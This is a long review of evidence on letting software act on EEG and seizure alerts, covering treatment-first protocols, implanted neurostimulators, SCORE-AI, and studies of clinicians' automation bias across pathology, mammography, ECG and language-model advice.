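"Letting the software decide" can mean at least three arrangements, and evidence for one does not support the others. Software could start urgent treatment, with an expert reviewing the recording afterwards. It could clear recordings that are plainly normal and pass the rest to a reader. Or it could replace the reader for one defined task, such as classifying routine EEGs in a clinic that has no neurologist. A mistake in the first arrangement usually means the patient gets a drug they did not need, while a mistake in the other two may mean that nobody sees an abnormality.

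### Treating first and reviewing later

Whether an alert should trigger treatment depends on the stakes as well as on how often the alert is right. Let *p* be its positive predictive value, *B* the benefit of treating a true case at once, and *H* the harm of treating a false one. Acting on every alert does more good than harm when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

Kamousi's recordings had 9 correct alerts and 24 wrong ones. At that ratio, the benefit must be more than 24 ÷ 9, or about 2.7, times the harm. One dose of a benzodiazepine for a closely watched patient might pass that test. An anaesthetic coma, with a ventilator and days in intensive care, would need an enormous benefit. The benefit is smaller if an expert can look within minutes, because *B* counts only what the patient gains by not waiting.

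Two community hospitals in New Jersey came close to this arrangement in 2021. Ward and colleagues describe how ten critical care fellows (doctors in specialist training) used the Ceribell system when conventional EEG was unavailable. A fellow fitted the headband, watched the patient for five minutes and let the recording run for up to two hours. The fellow looked up the seizure burden and followed a treatment chart with separate instructions for burdens below 10%, between 10% and 70%, and above 70%. Senior doctors were available if needed. On the next working day, the patient had a standard EEG and a neurologist read the overnight trace.

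Of 88 patients, 19 had a significant seizure burden. The follow-up EEG confirmed seizures in four patients, and the hospitals transferred another five immediately because they needed continuous monitoring. Two patients with a burden of 0% had seizures on the later EEG. These results make it hard to tell how often the chart led to the right treatment, because by the next day a seizure that the drugs had stopped looks the same as a false alarm. Transfers fell from 2 to 1.1 a month, but the statistical uncertainty was wide enough that there may have been no change.

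Under the stricter protocol that Shivamurthy and colleagues studied, which also requires high clinical suspicion, five alerts were unconfirmed. Expert readings of these ranged from brief seizures and grey-zone patterns to diffuse slowing. With advice from neurology, staff treated the patients whose patterns were seizures or close to them. An alert can therefore be wrong about status epilepticus and still identify a patient whom a neurologist would choose to treat, so *H*, the harm of a false alert, is smaller than a simple count of false alarms suggests.

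### A device that already acts alone

Some people with epilepsy have an implanted device that treats them without a person approving each treatment. Responsive neurostimulation is used when drugs have failed to control focal epilepsy, in which seizures start in a limited part of the brain. A surgeon sets a small stimulator into the skull and runs leads to one or two places where the seizures begin. The stimulator continuously monitors the electrical activity there and compares it with patterns a neurologist has programmed. When it detects a match, it sends a brief burst of current to disrupt the activity.

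Clinicians do not approve individual bursts of stimulation, and could not, because a device may deliver hundreds a day. The FDA approved NeuroPace's system in 2013. *Responsive cortical stimulation for the treatment of medically intractable partial epilepsy* (Morrell, 2011) reports the main trial, in which 191 patients received the implant. Seizures fell by 37.9% in patients with stimulation on and by 17.3% in those with it off.

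Neurologists accept that this device acts without their approving each event, though many of them would object to a headband that ordered a sedative. One reason is that the neurologist sets the rule in advance, choosing the detection pattern from the recordings of a patient already known to have epilepsy, and adjusts it over months. The device also stores samples of what it detected, which the neurologist reviews before changing the settings. A false detection does very little harm, since each burst of stimulation lasts a fraction of a second and patients usually feel nothing.

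A hospital alert shares only some of these features. Nobody has tuned the detector to a man who arrived an hour ago, and nobody yet knows whether he has epilepsy. A sedative acts on his whole body for hours, and later review can stop the next dose but cannot withdraw one already given. A protocol that permits one modest dose once seizure burden reaches a threshold the hospital set in advance has some of the implant's safeguards, but an automatic anaesthetic infusion would have hardly any.

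The precedent also involves a simple detector that a doctor can adjust. *Rewiring the brain* (Kahlon, Umasuthan and Debnath, 2026) describes implants driven by machine learning as early-stage and highly investigational. Its example is NET-TEN, an experimental chip built to detect seizures directly from brain signals. The chip does not yet reliably separate seizures from the abnormal activity between them, and electrical interference can cause errors.

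### Clearing the normal recordings

Expert readers spend much of their day on normal recordings. In *Real-world evaluation of an automated EEG spike detection software*, a study at one specialist centre, the final report was normal for 306 of 484 EEGs (63%). If software could safely clear half of those, readers would have 153 fewer recordings to examine, nearly a third of the total. *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* suggests a role for AI prescreening, which could let patients have a first EEG near home, with only some recordings sent on to experts. It describes two existing systems as particularly suited to identifying EEGs free of epileptiform abnormalities, the sharp discharges between seizures that point to epilepsy.

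An EEG without such discharges may still be abnormal. At the specialist centre, 53 recordings contained them, but another 125 were abnormal in some other way, such as slow waves in one region of the brain. A program that looks only for sharp discharges would clear those 125 as normal. Whoever sets up the system has to decide which findings make a recording abnormal, and the software must be able to recognise all of them. A cautious version would also refer any recording it could not classify with confidence to an expert, an approach known as selective prediction.

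Fewer EEGs can be cleared as normal in hospital emergencies. In the series of 157 emergency patients, only 20% of the EEGs were normal, and 44% showed slow activity. Clearing a recording in this setting means declaring it free of seizures, which is a narrower finding and riskier to get wrong.

Software is also easy to overrate at this task. Shivamurthy and colleagues had one patient with nonconvulsive status epilepticus among 166, so software that cleared every patient would have been right about that diagnosis in 165 of them, or 99.4%. A high share of correct clearances means little when so few patients have the condition. Hospitals need to know how many true cases the software misses, and they can learn this only if experts keep reading some of the cleared recordings.

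### SCORE-AI and the clinic without a neurologist

SCORE-AI, a program that interprets routine EEGs, is the most developed candidate for replacing a reader. Tveit, Aurlien and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Interpretation of Clinical Electroencephalograms Using Artificial Intelligence*, trained it on 30,493 recordings that 17 experts had labelled in a standard vocabulary. It uses the EEG signal and the patient's age and sex to classify each recording as normal or abnormal. It then classifies the abnormal recordings by whether they contain epileptiform discharges and whether the abnormality is confined to one area. This covers much more of a reader's work than counting seizures does.

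The researchers tested SCORE-AI on three further sets of recordings. Eleven experts had each read one set of 100, and 14 experts had shared the reading of a second set of 9,785. SCORE-AI's area under the curve was between 0.89 and 0.96 across the categories. This is the chance that the program scores a random recording with the abnormality higher than a random one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Its classifications matched the experts' about as closely as the experts' matched one another's.

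Agreement with experts cannot show that a program is better than they are, so the smallest test is the most interesting. It used 60 recordings for which video-EEG had captured the patients' habitual attacks and independently established what they were. According to Kahlon and colleagues, SCORE-AI was right in 88.3% of these, and the consensus of three human experts in 83.3%. The program had higher specificity (90% against 73.3%) and somewhat lower sensitivity (86.7% against 93.3%). The difference in overall accuracy is three recordings, which is enough to call the program comparable to the experts on this task but far too little to call it superior.

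A later study tested the unchanged program on 104 patients from a different part of the world, recorded with different equipment. The reference standard came from health records and long-term follow-up. Ryvlin and colleagues report that SCORE-AI again performed as well as experienced readers. Most of the patients were over 15, so the study offers less reassurance about children. The parent group of Natus Medical, which employs two of Ryvlin's co-authors, sells the program as autoSCORE. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Australia have approved it.

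Sándor Beniczky, a Danish professor of clinical neurophysiology who helped develop SCORE-AI, said in a podcast reported on by The Hospitalist that the software could work "in place of experts in underprivileged areas, where expertise is missing". Where experts are available, he suggested, it could presort recordings for busy doctors. His case is persuasive for routine EEGs. The recording takes about half an hour, the patient is usually stable, and later visits give a chance to correct a wrong result. In a country without neurologists, the EEG might otherwise go unread.

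Beniczky also co-wrote Ryvlin's review, which argues that AI tools should augment clinical judgement, not replace it. The two positions are compatible if the program replaces the person who reads the trace while a health worker still weighs its report against the patient's history. That worker can question a report of epilepsy in someone who plainly faints at the sight of blood, but cannot question the reading itself, so the software decides that part of the diagnosis.

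None of this transfers directly to the intensive care unit. SCORE-AI's developers excluded critically ill patients, and Ryvlin and colleagues list them among the groups for future work. Luo and colleagues caution against assuming that software will be as accurate with a ten-electrode headband in an emergency room as with a full set of electrodes in a quiet laboratory.

Other programs are closer to clinical use. Kahlon and colleagues describe SPaRCNet, which was trained on more than 6,000 intensive care EEGs to classify seizures and related patterns, and which matched or exceeded most of 20 specialists. They also describe a seizure detector for newborns. When its developers substituted it for one of the human reviewers on a panel, agreement within the panel did not change significantly. By that test, the detector disagreed with the panel no more than a person would have, although a panel can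 agree and be wrong. Kahlon and colleagues still want a neurologist to supervise both kinds of program.

### When a clinician makes the answer worse

A wider argument for delegation holds that adding a clinician to a good system can lower its accuracy. This follows from simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of the software's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that a reviewer wrongly overturns, and *b* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. The review improves overall accuracy only when

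(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *a*.

Suppose the software is right about 950 of 1,000 recordings. If a reviewer corrects 30 of its 50 errors but also overturns 38 of its right answers, the number of right answers falls to 942. As the software improves, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn by mistake.

Experiments show that doctors can gain little from using a language model that outperforms them, though not that this always happens. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

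Later trials found a smaller gap. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with a system that pointed out where its opinion differed from theirs. Clinicians scored 85% when the system gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave its opinion second, and 75% with conventional resources. The system alone scored 90%, but this was not a statistically significant improvement on the two arrangements that combined it with clinicians. How clinicians and software work together seems to matter a good deal, so a poor result from one arrangement is weak grounds for removing the clinician from all of them.

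Whether the inequality holds also depends on whether the display is red or green. Most of the red alerts in Kamousi's recordings were wrong, so a reviewer has many errors to correct and few correct results to overturn. The reverse is true for green displays, nearly all of which are right. However, the inequality counts all errors equally, and some are more serious than others. A reviewer who finds one missed case of status epilepticus may be worth having even if they also order several unnecessary repeat EEGs.

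### What simulated cases can show

Microsoft published a comparison of its system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians in *Science* on October 22, 2026. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes how both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

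These results weaken the objection that software lacks clinical context, because MAI-DxO requested the history and chose the next test. The physicians made mistakes too, getting about half of the simulated emergency cases wrong.

These figures are much weaker evidence about seizure monitoring. In a simulated case, someone has already described the patient in words and test results, and the correct answer is settled. An overnight EEG is noisy, an electrode may be working loose, and experts may disagree about what the recording shows even afterwards. A sedative given in error also harms no one in a simulation. The physicians were generalists, so the study does not compare software with an epileptologist reading a trace, and these figures compare the system only with doctors who were not using it. To settle whether an alert should stand without review, researchers would have to run the software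 on live recordings, alone and with a reader, and track patient outcomes.

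## How often clinicians follow wrong automated advice

The arguments for expert review and for delegation both depend on what clinicians do when the software is wrong. A human check is worthwhile if they usually notice the error, but it adds delay and little protection if they usually follow the software. Researchers have studied this far more in other branches of medicine than in epilepsy, using tissue slides, mammograms, written cases and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They report rates from 0.2% to 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted.

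### Counting correct answers that become wrong

In the most informative study design, a clinician answers a case alone, sees advice that is sometimes wrong, and then gives a final answer. Researchers count the answers that changed from right to wrong after the advice, known in the literature as accepted negative consultations. They need the unaided answer because a clinician who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone.

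The result can look small or large depending on the denominator. Suppose a doctor makes 100 decisions and the advice is wrong in ten of them. The doctor's initial answer was right in six of those ten, but in two of the six the doctor switches to the wrong advice. Those two switches are 2% of all decisions, but 33% of the six. A hospital can use the 2% figure to estimate how many new errors to expect, provided its own software is wrong equally often. If its software has a different error rate, the 33% figure is the better one to apply because it describes how the doctor responds to wrong advice.

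The design has three weaknesses. People who have committed to an answer have a reason to defend it, as in Kerr's seizure study, so the method may understate deference in a hospital where the display is in view from the start. People change their minds on a second look even without advice. The method is also poorly suited to studying omission errors, because a reader who has already searched the whole image cannot skip the search when the software flags nothing. Researchers usually study those errors by having people read the same cases twice, weeks apart, once with the software and once without.

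### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then again two weeks later with an estimate from a working program. The program was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Laboratories need this percentage because some genetic tests fail when a sample contains too little tumour, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one common test.

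In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the participant switched to the software's side of the 25% threshold. Twenty-nine of those changes corrected a mistake and 38 created one, which gives the 7% rate of automation bias that Rosbach and colleagues report. The changes created nine more mistakes than they corrected, even though the average error across estimates fell from roughly 14 percentage points to 12. Nobody reread the images without the program, so some of the 67 changes may be ordinary inconsistency. However, the 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, so it understates how often these experts switched to the program's answer when they were right and it was wrong.

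The same experiment measured anchoring, the pull of a suggested number on a person's own. If *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the weight of the advice is

(*F* − *I*) ÷ (*A* − *I*).

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees the program's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of all the estimates, the participants' own first judgement had a weight of 0.55 and the program's had 0.44. Nearly equal weights are sensible when the two estimates are independent and equally good. It is worrying, however, that the program's estimate still influenced participants when it was poor, although less strongly.

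Doctors using language models show a similar mixture of benefit and harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physician saw the answer chosen by a system called CORA, with passages it had retrieved from guidelines and a textbook, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

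The physicians faced wrong advice while holding a right answer 48 times, and gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35%), or 2.3% of all 736 decisions. They adopted correct advice more often, in 64% of the cases where they needed it, so they were not following CORA blindly. When they judged that at least one passage shown beside CORA's wrong answer supported it, they abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no passage seemed to. The passages may not explain all of this difference, because the researchers did not assign their quality at random, and a physician who was already wavering may have judged them more generously.

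*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial that randomised the quality of the advice. It ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the model's advice unaltered, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

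Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other cases, the loss in the cases with errors was probably about twice the average. However, the comparison group received good advice and no group worked without the model, so part of the gap is help that the second group did not get. The trial therefore cannot show how far bad advice lowered physicians' performance below their unaided level. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another randomised experiment with written cases, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased recommendations did lower clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

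*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much lower rate, from a trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without a program called PulmoFoundation. Accuracy fell after the advice in 0.6% of observations, and the researchers classed 12 observations (0.2%) as harm from adopting the program's wrong answer. The rate could be low because the pathologists resisted wrong advice or because they seldom received any. It still helps to balance the results of experiments in which the advice is wrong a third or half of the time.

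All of these experiments tested wrong suggestions. Missing suggestions matter at least as much in seizure monitoring, because a green display means that the system has given no warning. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, assessed them again with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed. The median reader detected 71% of those cancers (about ten) alone, but 39% (about five or six) with the program. With the program, the readers' eyes also came to rest slightly less often on these images (0.44 times a second, against 0.47 alone), so they may have searched less thoroughly as well as judged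 differently.

The readers handled the program's false alarms better than its missed cancers. On healthy mammograms that the program had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39% when they used it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such image, on which six of ten readers marked a false abnormality unaided and only two did so with the program. The program had given its marks on that image low suspicion scores, between 10% and 35%, which may have reassured them. The researchers concluded that people may dismiss a false mark but fail to make up for a missing one, and advised developers to reduce missed cancers first. A hospital that worries only about false seizure alerts would overlook missed seizures, the type of error these readers handled worse.

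### Mammograms and the 2012 review

The best-known older experiment is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how the researchers built trust with ten correct suggestions, then showed 40 more mammograms, 12 of them with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Like Qazi's trial, the study compared good advice with bad, so these drops combine the loss of useful help with the harm from misleading advice.

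Rosbach and colleagues report that Goddard's 2012 review found negative consultation rates of 6% to 11% across several medical specialties, close to their own 7%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each rate depends on how often the advice was wrong in that experiment. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice raises the chance of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms, so a doctor who would err in 20 of 100 cases unaided would err in about 25 with wrong advice.

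Physicians also follow wrong advice when they believe it comes from a person. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Sánchez reports that it reduced diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice when unsure. This weakens the assumption that patients would be safer if the wrong advice came from a colleague by phone instead of from an automated display.

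### Computer-read electrocardiograms

Computer-read ECGs are the closest parallel to automated seizure detection. A program interprets a noisy electrical signal, a doctor who may have little training in reading it sees the result immediately, and an expert reviews it later, if at all. Because these programs have been in clinical use for decades, researchers can study errors that occurred in practice, not just errors inserted for an experiment.

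Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, reviewed six months of ECGs from 31 Swedish health centres, covering 988 patients in whom a computer program had reported one of these two rhythm disturbances. Both raise the risk of stroke and often lead doctors to prescribe blood thinners. Experts judged the program wrong in 89 cases (9%). Extra heartbeats explained about half of the errors, and major interference appeared in a tenth. Doctors had noted their own interpretation in 77 of the 89 cases, and in 36 of those (47%) they had accepted the error. Twelve patients started blood thinners they did not need, though none had a recorded major bleed.

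In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time. This supports expert review, although doctors presumably asked when they already had doubts.

Hospital doctors caught more errors than primary care physicians. Lindow and colleagues cite a study by Bogun and colleagues in which the ordering physician left 24% of wrong readings uncorrected, and a later one by Bae and colleagues in which the figure was about 15%. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) report in *Black Box Warning* that 10% of patients in Bogun's study received unnecessary drugs as a result. An experiment with primary care physicians by Hillson and colleagues included two recordings with a wrong computer reading of the rhythm, which 76% and 90% of the physicians failed to correct.

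These figures don't show how many doctors would have misread the same traces alone, but a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, also described by Lindow and colleagues, does. Hospital residents interpreted ECGs with and without the computer's reading. When that reading was wrong, they made errors in 52% of cases with it and 43% without it, so only nine percentage points are attributable to the computer. Counting all the residents' errors in these cases as automation bias would have overstated its effect almost sixfold.

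### Who defers, and under what conditions

Experienced clinicians generally defer less to automated advice. In Rosbach's experiment, reliance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (from under five years to five to ten, and so on). *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports a simulation in which automation bias occurred in 36% of the cases designed to provoke it, and the least experienced of the six radiologists were the most susceptible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that junior and non-specialist clinicians also agree more often with incorrect AI output.

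But experience offers only partial protection, and the pattern is not always consistent. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed many more cancers when the program missed them. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, a study of 159,630 recordings, physicians changed about 30% of the computer's readings. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. A change is not necessarily a correction, so the most senior group may have been deferring to the computer or may have found less worth changing.

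The effects of time pressure are also mixed. Rosbach's participants judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. Under pressure, they gave the program's estimate more weight, 0.48 compared with 0.41. Harmful switches were equally frequent, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition, but under pressure the resulting answers were further from the truth, by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. The researchers did not test that difference statistically because there were so few cases. They note that earlier studies outside medicine also conflict, as some found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less.

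A countdown does not closely reproduce the pressures of a busy night. In the large ECG study, physicians were more likely to change the computer's reading outside normal hours, whereas one would expect fewer changes if tired doctors simply accepted it. This does not show that night staff are more vigilant, because patients who need an ECG at night may be sicker and have traces that are harder for computers to read. But the finding does make it unsafe to assume that doctors defer to the computer more on every night shift.

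Rosbach and colleagues cite experiments that found automation bias in people doing only one task, although researchers had long associated it with multitasking. The difficulty of verifying the output may matter regardless of workload. *Investigating the effect of clinical history before electrocardiogram interpretation* reports that doctors who review an ECG after someone else are more likely to accept a wrong computer reading than those who read it first, perhaps because later reviewers cannot examine the patient. A neurologist reading an EEG from home is similarly unable to examine the patient.

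Participants in Rosbach's experiment who felt sure of their unaided answers relied on the program slightly less, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. Those who felt sure of their assisted answers had relied on it more. Average confidence also rose with the program, from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5. Agreeing with the software may have made people more confident. If so, a doctor's certainty after seeing an alert is weak evidence that the alert was right.

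### When advice does more good than harm

A clinician who accepts advice easily will follow some bad advice and benefit from a lot of good advice. Whether this helps on balance depends on how often the advice is wrong. Let *e* be the share of cases in which it is wrong. When the advice is right, it raises the share of correct answers by *g*, and when it is wrong, it lowers that share by *l*. Right advice occurs in 1 − *e* of cases, so the net change in accuracy is

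(1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *l*.

This is positive when *g* is greater than *e* × (*g* + *l*), or in other words when

*e* < *g* ÷ (*g* + *l*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that correct advice raises doctors' accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 60. The software would then reduce overall accuracy if it were wrong in more than about 14% of cases (0.10 ÷ 0.70). Per 1,000 cases, doctors would gain 30 correct answers if the software were wrong 10% of the time and lose 40 if it were wrong 20% of the time.

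Two of the experiments report enough data to calculate the effects of right and wrong advice. In Tsai's trial, right advice raised accuracy from 53% to 68%, and wrong advice lowered it from 57% to 48%. The counts published by Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. When CORA was right, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed six right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 16 percentage points. When it was wrong, they changed 17 right answers to wrong ones, a loss of 18 points.

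| | Gain when advice is right (*g*) | Loss when advice is wrong (*l*) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10 points | 60 points | 14% |
| Tsai's ECG trial | 15 points | 9 points | 63% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 16 points | 18 points | 47% |

CORA's actual error rate was 12.5%, far below its break-even point, which is why accuracy rose by nearly 12 points despite the spoiled answers. In both experiments, the advice could have been quite unreliable before it made doctors less accurate on average. The invented example is closer to the situation of Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists, who were 60 points more accurate when the suggestion was right than when it was wrong. That difference equals *g* + *l* if the two sets of mammograms were equally hard. If right suggestions had added 10 points, the break-even rate would have been about 17% for these radiologists and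 27% for the very experienced readers.

The formula gives every answer equal weight, but clinical errors seldom do equal harm. If each new error does three times as much harm as each correction prevents, *l* must be multiplied by three, and the break-even rate in the invented example drops from 14% to 5%.

*g* and *l* may also change as software improves. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of the safety of medical advice from language models, warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors. This is a danger to the patients affected, but it need not cancel the average benefit. In the invented example, if the error rate falls from 10% to 5% and doctors' greater trust raises *l* from 60 points to 90, the net gain still grows from 3 points to 5.

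### Planted errors and ordinary practice

Researchers plant errors because naturally occurring ones can be too rare to study. If software is wrong in 5% of cases, a participant who reads 20 will see one mistake on average. The suggestions in Dratsch's study were wrong in 30% of the test cases, and the altered advice in Qazi's was wrong in 50%. Sánchez reasonably argues that such experiments show that clinicians are susceptible but don't establish how large the effect is in routine care. The experiments could underestimate it, because participants who notice several errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, or overestimate it, because participants who know that no patient will suffer may check less carefully.

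The software's error rate in practice also depends on the task. It was 9% for the two rhythm diagnoses in Sweden, but *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* reports a rate of about 39% when the whole reading has to be correct.

A trial in ordinary practice directly measures the net effect of AI support, with errors occurring at their usual rate. Sweden's MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Some radiologists probably missed cancers because the software did, as Taib's readers had, but the AI-supported group as a whole still found more. AI support can therefore improve care in a screening programme even when laboratory studies find strong automation bias.

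Seizure alerts are harder to assess because their error rate depends so much on whether one counts all recordings or only the alerts. The 24 false alarms in Kamousi's study were 7% of all recordings but 73% of alerts, and the latter is higher than any of the break-even rates above. A doctor who treated each alert as a diagnosis could therefore do worse than one who had no alert. However, *g* may be much larger for a condition that nobody can see without an EEG, and we can't estimate it from Tsai's residents or Chanda's dermatologists.

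## What experiments show about seizure diagnosis with software help

Five experiments published between 2020 and 2026 compared people diagnosing seizures with and without software. They are closer to seizure monitoring than the studies of mammograms and ECGs, but three of them reported only overall accuracy, so they do not show what people did when the software was wrong. One experiment, which used written case histories, measured automation bias by systematically counting the right answers that readers gave up for the software's wrong ones. A small study of wearable EEG provides partial counts of these changes. Only one of the five, a randomised trial in newborn intensive care, tested bedside staff during live monitoring.

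### Persuaded or misled

Kerr and colleagues developed a program that uses a patient's history to estimate whether seizures are epileptic or functional. Patients with functional seizures wait an average of 8.6 years for the right diagnosis, and doctors treat 80% of them with antiseizure drugs in the meantime.

The researchers wrote up the histories of 117 adults with a definite diagnosis from video-EEG. Of these, 85 had only epileptic seizures, 26 had only functional ones, four had both, and two had attacks with another physical cause, such as a faint. Online, 163 readers completed 1,142 readings of these cases. They included 17 epileptologists, 19 general neurologists, and 51 people who were not clinicians. For each case, a reader chose one of four diagnoses from the history. The reader then saw the program's most likely diagnosis with its probability, chose again, and then learned the true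 answer.

Kerr and colleagues named five ways in which a reader could respond to the program's score:

| Category | Reader's first answer | Score | Reader's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | Wrong | Right | Switched to the score's answer |
| Not convinced | Wrong | Right | Did not switch to it |
| Misled | Right | Wrong | Switched to the score's answer |
| Overruled | Right | Wrong | Did not switch to it |
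| Error | Right | Right | Switched to a wrong answer |

Misled readers made the same kind of commission error counted in the pathology and dermatology experiments. The "error" category is a useful check on that count because it covers readers who abandoned a right answer without having received wrong advice.

A statistical model then sorted the readers into six groups according to how well they did on the cases, regardless of their training.

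| Group | Accuracy from history alone | Accuracy with the score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Highest | 75% | 72% | −3 |
| 2. Near highest | 67% | 82% | +15 |
| 3. Intermediate | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| 4. Intermediate | 59% | 55% | −4 |
| 5. Average | 41% | 60% | +19 |
| 6. Poor | 28% | 27% | −1 |

These figures come from the paper's summary table. Its main text gives smaller gains, 12 points for the near-highest group and 15 for the average group, and these are the ones it reports as statistically significant. Its discussion gives the two groups' starting accuracy as 70% and 44%. In every version, only these two groups, which contained 66% of the readers, improved.

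The score never misled the near-highest group. In the average group, accuracy rose by 21 points because the score persuaded people to correct their answers and fell by 4 points because it misled them, for a net gain of 17 points.

The 4 points look small partly because average readers often had no right answer to give up. Only 41% of their initial answers were right, and the score was wrong in about 24% of cases. If the two were unrelated, readers who started with the right answer saw a wrong score in only about 10% of all readings (0.41 × 0.24). Being misled in 4% of all readings would then mean giving up the right answer in roughly four out of ten of those cases, close to the 35% among the physicians who consulted CORA about dermatology questions.

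By the same reasoning, the reader was wrong and the score was right in about 45% of readings (0.59 × 0.76). Readers accepted the score in 21 of every 45 such cases, or 47%. These rough estimates suggest that average readers followed the score almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Kerr and colleagues credit both improving groups with recognising when to change their minds. That explanation fits the near-highest group, but the average group may have improved mainly because the score was right much more often than its members were.

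The near-highest group's perfect record also calls for some caution, because the group had only about 18 members and readers across the study saw a median of four cases each. The statistical model formed the groups partly from the answers people gave with the score, so readers who happened to use the score well could end up together. A hospital could not identify such readers in advance by job title, because some epileptologists and neurologists fell into the average group.

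### Written histories and live alerts

The readers in this study saw no EEG trace and no video. They judged what kind of illness explained a patient's attacks, often over a long period, and did not have to decide on a sedative within minutes. They also learned the true diagnosis after every case, so they could learn how far to trust the score, whereas a night doctor may never hear whether a seizure alert was right.

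Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how useful the score would be to the patients who most need a different diagnosis, because 73% of the patients had only epileptic seizures. A reader who gave that diagnosis every time would have been right in about 73% of cases, compared with 76% for the score, but would have missed every patient with functional seizures alone.

UPMC (2026), the medical centre linked to the Pittsburgh researchers, presented the tool as support for clinicians who don't specialise in neurology. Kerr and colleagues recruited too few emergency doctors, emergency nurses and primary care clinicians to assess its effect on these groups, who are also the most likely to face a seizure alert without being able to read the EEG. The response rate was under 1%, so the volunteers may have been unusually interested in seizures or software.

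### Correct advice that experts ignored

The 23 highest-performing readers, 14 of them seizure specialists, gained nothing from the score as a group, even though its errors overlapped only partly with theirs. When readers in the top three groups disagreed with the score, they changed their diagnosis 22% of the time, compared with 42% for groups 4 and 5. Rarely changing a diagnosis protects experts from wrong scores but also keeps them from benefiting from correct ones.

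Frankel, Lehmkuhle and colleagues (2021), in *Wearable Reduced-Channel EEG System for Remote Seizure Monitoring*, found something similar when experts read real EEGs. Three epileptologists reviewed recordings from 20 hospital patients who wore four small wireless sensors on the scalp. Ten patients had a total of 24 seizures, and the other ten had none. Each expert read every recording twice in random order, once plain and once with markers where a program had detected possible seizures. The experts did not know they were seeing the same patients twice.

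The program alone detected an average of 90% of each patient's seizures. The experts' majority opinion detected 61% without the markers and 68% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the markers, one expert improved by two points, one did not change, and one got four points worse. The experts also agreed less with one another when they had the markers.

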